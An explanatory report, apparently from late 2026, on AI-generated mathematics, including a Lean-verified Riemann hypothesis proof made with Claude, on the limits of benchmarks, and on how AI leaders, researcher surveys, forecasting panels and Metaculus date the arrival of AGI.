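On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an internal model. It withdrew three within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

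About 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People must check the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

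The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician who solved even a few long-standing problems in a year would be doing very well. No person could match this output, though the results vary in value, and checking them will take much longer than producing them did.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the errors in that estimate to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all these points, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If he was right, the errors in the estimate are as small as they can be, as the Hindustan Times'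 *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains.

Alpöge worked with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude and released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. A small program, the kernel, checks each step in such code against a few basic axioms. It doesn't use a language model, so Claude's fluency has no effect on whether it accepts an argument. Other programmers have written their own versions of the kernel, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

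Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of a file, but a person still has to make sure that the statement is the right one. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, reported four checks a day after the announcement, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

- The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
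- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several separately written programs checked the logic of the exported proof. Two of these come with formal proofs, which assume standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Sutherland also published a log of his own checks, which he ran with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled and that its five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the five extends the result to the Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions. The communities certified only the original hypothesis in their statement, but Sutherland checked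 all five theorems.

Accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The communities listed it among the programs that had checked the proof, while ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reported on 22 November that two runs with the kernel were still going. The kernel had already accepted every module separately, so this leaves little room for doubt. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, put his confidence in the proof at 98% or 99%, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

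Nobody, including Alpöge, yet understands the whole argument. He chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps in areas where he isn't an expert. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects that understanding the argument will take people a lot of hard work. It has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

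Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If the proof is correct, one person was able to solve the problem without AI. But Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks, and experienced forecasters had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

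Alpöge and Buckmaster also released a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations that day. They claim that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside, a stronger result than OpenAI's in September. By 22 November nobody outside their team had checked the proof, and they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, so it is less well established than the Riemann proof.

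### Where systems still do badly

The Riemann proof shows that correct work isn't always good work. Alpöge said his code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and he expects that much of it will turn out to be unnecessary. Readers of OpenAI's manuscripts had similar complaints. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop, Infobae reports, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't follow a paper on one of his favourite problems.

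The same thing happens in programming, where a change to a program can pass every automatic test and still be badly organised or break something that nobody wrote a test for. In a study METR published in March 2026, people who maintain open-source software reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests and would have rejected about half of them. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. The study is still a reason to read METR's own time horizons with caution, because programs also score most of the tasks used to measure them.

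Learning is another weakness. Burnell and colleagues haven't published profiles of real systems under their ten-faculty framework, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models under a similar one, which gives ten abilities equal weight. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which any healthy adult does every day. Agents with memory files have since appeared, but the files help more with facts and instructions than with skills.

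Models can also struggle to learn from material they are given. CL-bench, a test from February 2026, consists of questions about unfamiliar material, such as the rules of an invented game or the manual for an invented product, that a model can answer only by learning from it. Ten leading models solved an average of 17% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 24%. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that learning within a task has improved a great deal since then, but they don't show whether a system gets better at a job over several months.

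AI systems lag furthest behind people in physical work. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025, teams trained simulated robots to do 50 household jobs, such as tidying a room or preparing food. The winning system scored 26%, including credit for partly finished jobs. The organisers gave the teams recordings of people doing the same jobs by remote control, so the simulated body could do all of them. Real homes are harder because objects slip, bend and break in ways that a simulation only approximates.

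### Why high scores don't settle the question

A list of successes can hide a low success rate. OpenAI says its model failed on thousands of the problems it tried, but the company hasn't published those failures, and Sutherland thinks it should. If the model failed on 3,000 problems and made progress on 372, its success rate was about 11%. That would still be extraordinary for open research problems, but a mathematician who gave the model a specific problem would usually get no progress on it.

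How test designers choose questions also affects the comparison with people. ARC Prize picks puzzles that people can solve, which makes early models look weak, while Humanity's Last Exam uses questions that models had failed. The human comparison group varies just as much. OSWorld used students, METR times specialists, and the Remote Labor Index uses professionals' paid work. Models that beat the human score on different tests therefore haven't necessarily reached the same level.

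Some models have also seen test answers during training. SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from public open-source projects, was for a long time the best-known test of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said that leading models had seen some of the problems during training and that the test no longer measured coding ability well. Private questions reduce this risk, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis couldn't come from the training data because none is known. But many ordinary test questions closely resemble something on the web, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

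Some benchmark questions contain errors. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch revised FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Such errors usually make models look worse than they are, because correct answers can be marked wrong. They also make it hard to interpret the last few percentage points below a perfect score.

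The most serious problem is that nearly all these tests use tasks that can be scored quickly. Developers need the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so training and testing concentrate on the same part of human work. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still have trouble planning a wedding. Tests could cover such work, but they take longer when the work is harder to judge. Testing whether a system can do a job well for a year takes a year, and its developer will probably have replaced it by then.

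## When do the people running the projects expect human-level AI?

Most leaders of the large AI projects now expect AGI, or something beyond it, within about three years, but they rarely mean the same thing by "AGI". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, acknowledged in November 2026 that the term has no agreed definition, and his colleagues Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg set very different standards for it.

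### Hassabis's moving date

Hassabis's latest estimate is that AGI will arrive within two to three years, which puts it in 2028 or 2029. It comes from a profile that the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine published on 21 October 2026, according to the text in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The figure is in the reporter's words, and Hassabis's quoted remarks, "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer," are vaguer.

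The profile contrasts this with an estimate of three to five years, made earlier in 2026, but Hassabis's forecasts haven't moved steadily in one direction. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview from January 2025, he said AGI was probably three to five years away. That December he told Axios it could be five to ten years away, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026), and he gave the same range at Davos in January 2026. By June he was saying "2030 plus or minus a year", as *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) pointed out.

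Hassabis's date may be earlier partly because his definition of AGI has become less demanding. At Davos, he said AGI would also need physical intelligence, and gave elite athletes as an example. The October profile mentions only the full cognitive range of the human brain, so he may no longer count physical skill.

Hassabis's list of the abilities AI still lacks has changed much less than his predicted date for AGI. In January 2025 the list included reasoning, planning and long-term memory. A year later, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported that he thought AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He named nearly the same problems that April, according to *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* (The Decoder). A forecast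 of two to three years therefore assumes that researchers will soon solve these long-standing problems.

In the April interview, Hassabis also said DeepMind was "pretty much on track" with Legg's 2010 forecast that AGI would take 20 years. Yet in 2015 Hassabis had publicly called AGI "many decades away".

"Updating nearer and nearer" is also somewhat odd, because a forecaster who expects new evidence to keep shortening the estimate should shorten it now. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks how published forecasts change, makes this point about its own forecast.

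### The Einstein test

Hassabis thinks AGI should match the best human minds, not just ordinary ones. At Davos he said it should be able to devise a new theory of physics or create a new genre of art. To test its scientific ability, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and seeing whether it makes the discovery itself.

There are two versions. In the first, which Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) takes from the October profile, the system knows what people knew in 1901 and has to reach Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity. In the second, in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026), the system's knowledge stops at 1911 and it has to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The second version gives the system a larger hint, because by 1911 Einstein had already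 published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. The system would still have to find the mathematics to turn this idea into a theory.

Either version would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1901 than a modern model trains on, so a system might fail for lack of data. Later knowledge could leak in through modern editions of old books, or through the question itself, since the people asking it know which puzzle mattered. Hassabis also requires a system to be equally inventive in other fields, and one success in physics wouldn't show that.

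The recent mathematical results don't meet this standard. Hassabis said at Davos that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one, and a human mathematician proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859.

### Legg's "minimal AGI"

Legg's first threshold is much lower. He calls a system "minimal AGI" if it can do at least the kinds of mental work that people typically can. Such a system could fail the Einstein test, since nearly everyone would. His "full AGI" covers everything human minds have achieved, including new physical theories and great symphonies, so it's close to what Hassabis means by AGI.

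In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg describes how he would test for minimal AGI. Evaluators would first give the system a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which they know how people typically perform. Failing any one would disqualify it. A team would then spend a month or more looking for any ordinary mental task that the system couldn't do, and could examine its inner workings. If they found none, Legg would accept the system as minimal AGI for practical purposes.

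Minimal AGI is harder to reach than it sounds because Legg's test allows no gaps. "Competent AGI", in the 2023 paper he co-wrote, only requires a system to do *most* cognitive tasks. In the same December 2025 interview, he named two gaps: continual learning and reasoning about what is in a picture. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing either.

He guessed then that minimal AGI was about two years away, though it could be one or five. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expected full AGI three to six years after that, or roughly between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's Davos estimate of 2031 to 2036 was broadly compatible with that range, but his October estimate is earlier than all of it, so the two founders either disagree now or have changed what they mean by AGI.

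On 16 September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reported that by late November he had raised it to 65%, after a run of scientific results that included the Riemann proof. Those results are indirect evidence at best, because research mathematics wasn't among the gaps he had named. It's unclear whether the new figure includes 2028 itself. The earlier one apparently did, since he joked in 2023 that people would tell him in 2029 that he'd been wrong.

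Legg doesn't expect minimal AGI to replace all workers. He thinks robots won't be able to do a plumber's job in the short to medium term, and will then take quite a while to become as cheap as a plumber. He could be right about 2028 even if the full automation of labour takes decades.

### A forecast from before DeepMind

Legg had already settled on these dates when language models could barely write a sentence. In December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He then worked out a probability distribution in which the most likely year was 2025 and the mean was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In a 2011 questionnaire, he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, so he had become much less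 sure that it would come by the 2030s.

He explained his reasoning on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. Around 2001, after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil, he became convinced that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He thought methods that could use more of both would become increasingly valuable, so researchers would probably find them. He calculated that during the 2020s they would be able to train a system on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to eventually lead to AGI.

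Much of this was right, which is a good reason to take him seriously, but his timing was a little too optimistic. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations per second by 2020, but it took until 2022. At the end of 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI", with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, within eight years. DeepMind's Gato, which had most of those abilities, appeared more than ten years later. These results don't show whether more computing power and data will lead to AGI.

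### Amodei, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei defined "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. In November 2024, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that such AI would arrive by 2026 or 2027 if recent progress continued, but that it could still take much longer. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) gives his prediction as "AGI likely by 2026–2027", without that caveat. In January 2025 he predicted AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, as Kanchwala notes. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power".

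Sam Altman has become more confident without settling on a definition of AGI. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By the end of that year he called the term underdefined and wished people could agree that AGI had already "whooshed by", as Kantrowitz put it to Hassabis at Davos. Hassabis replied that AGI shouldn't become a marketing term. Legg also rejected recent claims by OpenAI and Nvidia executives that AGI had arrived.

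Elon Musk usually predicts AI smarter than any single person, but he doesn't say how to measure that. Mark Zuckerberg doesn't give a year.

| Leader | Earlier statements | Latest statement | Dates already past or close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | May 2023: perhaps "just a few years"; January 2025: 3–5 years; January 2026: 5–10 years | October 2026: 2–3 years | The 2025 estimate begins in January 2028 |
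| Legg | 2023: 50% by 2028 | November 2026: 65%, for minimal AGI | 2025, his most likely year in 2009, has passed |
| Amodei | November 2024: 2026 or 2027, if progress continued; January 2025: 2–3 years | January 2026: possibly 1–2 years, possibly much longer | 2026 is nearly over |
| Altman | February 2023: "soon or far in the future"; September 2024: superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | February 2026: early superintelligence perhaps a couple of years away | None |
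| Musk | July 2023: superintelligence in 5–6 years; March 2024: smarter than any one person in 2025 | January 2026: smarter than any one person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2025 has passed; 2026 is nearly over |
| Zuckerberg | July 2025: superintelligence "now in sight" | No year | None |

Musk's prediction of 2025 is the most clearly wrong. Amodei's dates are harder to judge because he attached conditions to them, and models that prove famous theorems already meet part of his definition. But current models don't yet outperform almost everyone at almost everything, so progress in 2027 would have to be very fast for him to be right about the rest.

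### What leaders know

Leaders of AI companies see models months before anyone else, and they know which experiments failed and how much computing power the next training run will use. This knowledge is most useful for forecasting the next year or so. It helps less with problems that have no known solution, such as continual learning, unless a laboratory has found one and kept it secret. Even then, leaders would have to judge how well a promising small experiment would work in a commercial model.

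Several of them have also changed their public forecasts by years within months. Between January and October 2026, Hassabis's range went from 2031–2036 to 2028–2029. Agents improved a great deal in that time, and Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to them. But the two ranges don't overlap, so anyone relying on the January one would have had to discard it nine months later.

### Does self-interest explain the dates?

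Predicting an early date can help a company raise money, recruit staff and persuade governments to pay attention. In a video for investors released on 10 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. The company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. Anthropic has since gone public, and OpenAI may follow in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

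Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. He may still believe his dates, but this motive is a reason to treat them with some caution.

Leaders' requests for a slowdown seem to count against the charge of self-interest, but they also advertise how powerful the companies' products are. "We need to slow down," Amodei said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) in September, weeks before his company applied to sell shares, and Legg called the proposal "worth considering". Amodei told investors that the company which gets the risks right will have society's trust and its "license to operate", so caution is part of Anthropic's pitch. Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023, the same month he registered xAI. A request to slow down may show that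 a leader sincerely expects powerful AI soon, but it doesn't show that the forecast is right.

Statements that work against a speaker's interests are better evidence. Zuckerberg has said that agents are advancing more slowly than he expected, although Meta's newest products are agents. Hassabis pushed back his date during 2025, and FutureSearch found that Amodei did too, while Anthropic was still raising money from private investors. Most independent forecasters with no model to sell also moved to later dates that year. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster in FutureSearch's collection who changed their date moved it earlier. If the leaders' dates were only marketing, the leaders would have had little reason to push them back when most other forecasters did.

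People inside a company can also disagree with its sales pitch, as LeCun did at Meta. In December 2025, Legg estimated that human-level AI was about two years away, while Hassabis, at the same company, estimated five to ten years. Much of that gap came from their different definitions.

Some leaders also held these beliefs before they had anything to gain from them. In 2007, 14 years before Anthropic existed, Amodei told a friend that AI would surpass the human brain by 2040, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. When Legg published his forecast in 2009, talking about AGI was more likely to hurt a career than help it. He wrote under the post that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers because they feared other academics would think they were cranks.

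These early statements make it unlikely that Legg and Amodei invented their expectations to please investors. But people who expect AGI soon are also the most likely to work on it. When a reader of Legg's blog challenged his narrow range of dates, Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed the same research had similar estimates, but that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

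## What do surveys and forecasting panels say?

Broader surveys avoid some of this selection. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, most of whom don't run a company trying to build AGI. Other organisations have put similar questions to economists, skilled forecasters and volunteers. The middle dates from these groups run from 2028 to 2098. Much of that range is due to the questions describing very different machines, and some is due to who answered and when.

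### Four surveys of AI researchers

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

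All four surveys covered high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The last two columns give the year by which each has a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
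|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. The forecast date moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 18 years earlier over the next two surveys. The 2022 survey closed a few months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The forecast date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 66 years earlier by 2024.

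The newest HLMI date, 2042, is 16 years away, so the median researcher in that survey doesn't quite expect a wait of decades. But the combined forecast leaves a 50% chance that HLMI will come after 2042 or not at all. The answers were 21 months old when they were published. The respondents hadn't seen GPT-5, the agents of 2026 or the recent mathematical proofs, and many might give earlier dates today.

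### How thousands of answers become one year

Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each, estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability of HLMI by each one.

The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's three answers. They used the gamma distribution, a flexible curve that statisticians often use for waiting times, and averaged the results:

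F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here F₁(t) is the chance that the first person gives to HLMI within t years, and n is the number of people. The published date is the year in which F reaches 50%. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50% and the published date is 2047, although only one of the three would have picked that year.

A fitted gamma curve always approaches 100%, so someone who thinks HLMI may be impossible looks like someone who expects it very late. Averaging can also make the published date unstable when respondents disagree strongly. If half were sure of 2035 and half were sure of 2095, the average would stay at 50% for sixty years, and a few changes of mind could move the date by decades. Real opinions aren't that polarised, but the individual curves in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* vary very widely.

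The two versions of the question gave different results, though they should agree. In 2023, answers from people given probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040), while answers from people given dates reached it after 34 years (2057). The published date of 2047 combines both halves of the survey. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern.

This difference is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. But that drop was also clear among people who received the fixed-probabilities version in each year, so the wording doesn't explain it.

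### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" makes a far bigger difference. In the 2023 survey, it moved the date from 2047 to 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in 2024. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for full automation of labour. But the survey software assigned topics at random, so it's unlikely one group was simply more optimistic than the other.

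The earlier questions may explain part of the gap. Before estimating when all jobs would be automated, respondents gave dates for several specific jobs, including one they thought would be among the last automated. People asked about "every task" didn't do this first and may have pictured a typical office task. If so, the later date reflects more careful thought about hard cases, and the HLMI date is too early for what its definition literally requires. The exercise could also have distorted the answers, because someone who has just given a distant date for the hardest job they can think of will probably give an even later one for all jobs.

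Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents who worry about war or economic collapse would therefore give later dates for full automation, and the HLMI date would be too early as a forecast of what will happen. It's hard to believe that this accounts for the 69-year gap between the dates, because the average respondent would have to consider such disruption extremely likely.

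*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have imagined people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines could do everything better. The instructions told them to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage. If many didn't, the 2116 date partly reflects how long they expect people to prefer human workers, which makes it much less useful as a forecast of technology.

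The review also considers whether respondents may not have thought carefully, and some of the answers support that. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median answers for full automation in 2016 were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These round numbers look like rough impressions. In 2023 the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that a machine could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, yet the combined HLMI forecast gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027. Part of the mismatch arises because the first figure is a median and the second is an average, which a few very confident people can pull up, but the answers still don't fit together well.

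The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know what causes the gap between 2047 and 2116. Without an explanation, there is no good reason to prefer either date or to choose one in between. The surveys show the direction of change fairly well, because both dates moved earlier after 2022 while the wording stayed the same. They also show that a large share of published researchers think HLMI could come within two decades and that many others think it won't.

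### Who answered, and who didn't

A response rate of 10% or 15% leaves plenty of room for bias. When Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results on a discussion forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently.

The survey team had tried to prevent self-selection by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in the invitation. They also compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts and campaigners can't have dominated the sample. Low response rates are also normal for surveys this large. An analysis of 199 surveys suggests that one sent to more than 20,000 people will get a response rate of around 10%.

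It's harder to correct for people who were never invited. Leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so their staff are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, and they may well think differently. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at companies and universities in August and September 2025, and the academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. Including more company researchers in the survey would probably have produced earlier dates.

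*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists because pessimists about AI are less likely to enter the field.

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Both groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, so the difference has little to do with technical knowledge.

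### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the surveys are meant to record the full range of opinion about AI and people's reasons.

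The panel answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

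People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. To get an overall chance, each conditional chance has to be multiplied by 80%:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). If the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057. The same method gives roughly a one-in-three chance by October 2046, which would leave about a two-in-three chance that AGI of this kind is at least twenty years away or doesn't arrive this century.

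These figures are only illustrative, because they combine two separate group medians. The expert who gave the median answer on whether AGI will arrive may not have given the median answer on when. People who doubt that AGI will ever arrive may also give later dates for it, so possibly no panelist holds the combined view. An exact calculation would multiply each person's two answers, then combine the results across the panel.

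The institute's target is easier than HLMI in most respects, since it requires no robots and allows a machine to cost five times as much as a person. Yet the experts' conditional median is eight years later than the 2042 date AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2024. The demanding 90th-percentile standard may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that the panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect more obstacles between a capable model and one that can handle every office job.

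The panelists were predicting one another's opinions as well as the technology. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks most colleagues will need five years to accept it should answer 2050. An earlier question of this kind caused confusion. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, pointed out that the institute's report had presented forecasts of what panelists would say in 2030 as if they were ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected the wording. In this case the definition is fairly concrete, so the delay between AGI and agreement that it has arrived may be short, but nobody has measured it.

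The panel has come to expect a larger effect from AI. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI's effect by 2040 would most likely be that of a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% in mid-2025 to 53% by the spring of 2026.

### Can current methods get there?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey that asked about methods instead of dates. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two thirds of the respondents worked at universities.

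Progress since then has been much faster than one might expect from that figure, and current methods did not level off in 2025. Less than a year later, a model solved most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and in November 2026 Claude supplied key steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

But the respondents were asked about a different claim, that scaling would lead to AGI, which remains untested. Models still can't learn lasting skills on the job. It's also unclear what counts as a current approach. Developers have used more compute, but they have also greatly expanded reinforcement learning and given models tools, memory files and sub-agents. All of these existed in some form in March 2025, so sceptics and optimists could disagree about whether the improvements count as new methods.

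A much smaller poll from October 2026 suggests that opinion has partly shifted. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

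In the same poll, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. These add up to 66%, and 52.4% said AGI needs a breakthrough, so at least 18% of the respondents must have said both that it needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years away. Evidently some researchers expect the breakthrough soon, so the AAAI result doesn't imply that AGI will take decades. The poll is weak evidence for the exact percentages because it had so few respondents and there is little information about how Cybernews found them.

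### Metaculus

Volunteers on Metaculus can change their forecasts at any time, so the site gives a nearly continuous record of one crowd's opinion. In its harder question, the "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour conversation test and be able to direct a robot in assembling a model car.

| Date of forecast | Median | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2062 | 42 years |
| Late 2022 | 2042 | 20 years |
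| November 2024 | 2032 | 8 years |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 8 years |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 years |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 years |

The first three medians come from the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and the one for February 2026 comes from 80,000 Hours. The forecast date fell by about 32 years between 2020 and early 2025, rose by about three years during 2025, and had fallen slightly again by the summer of 2026. In July 2026, the median for the easier question, on "weakly general" AI, was August 2028.

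If the current median forecast is right, the 2020 forecast was about thirty years too late. The later forecasters have seen far more evidence, but their date could also be badly wrong, and they allow for that. In February 2026 they gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 2029 and a 50% chance that it would arrive after 2033.

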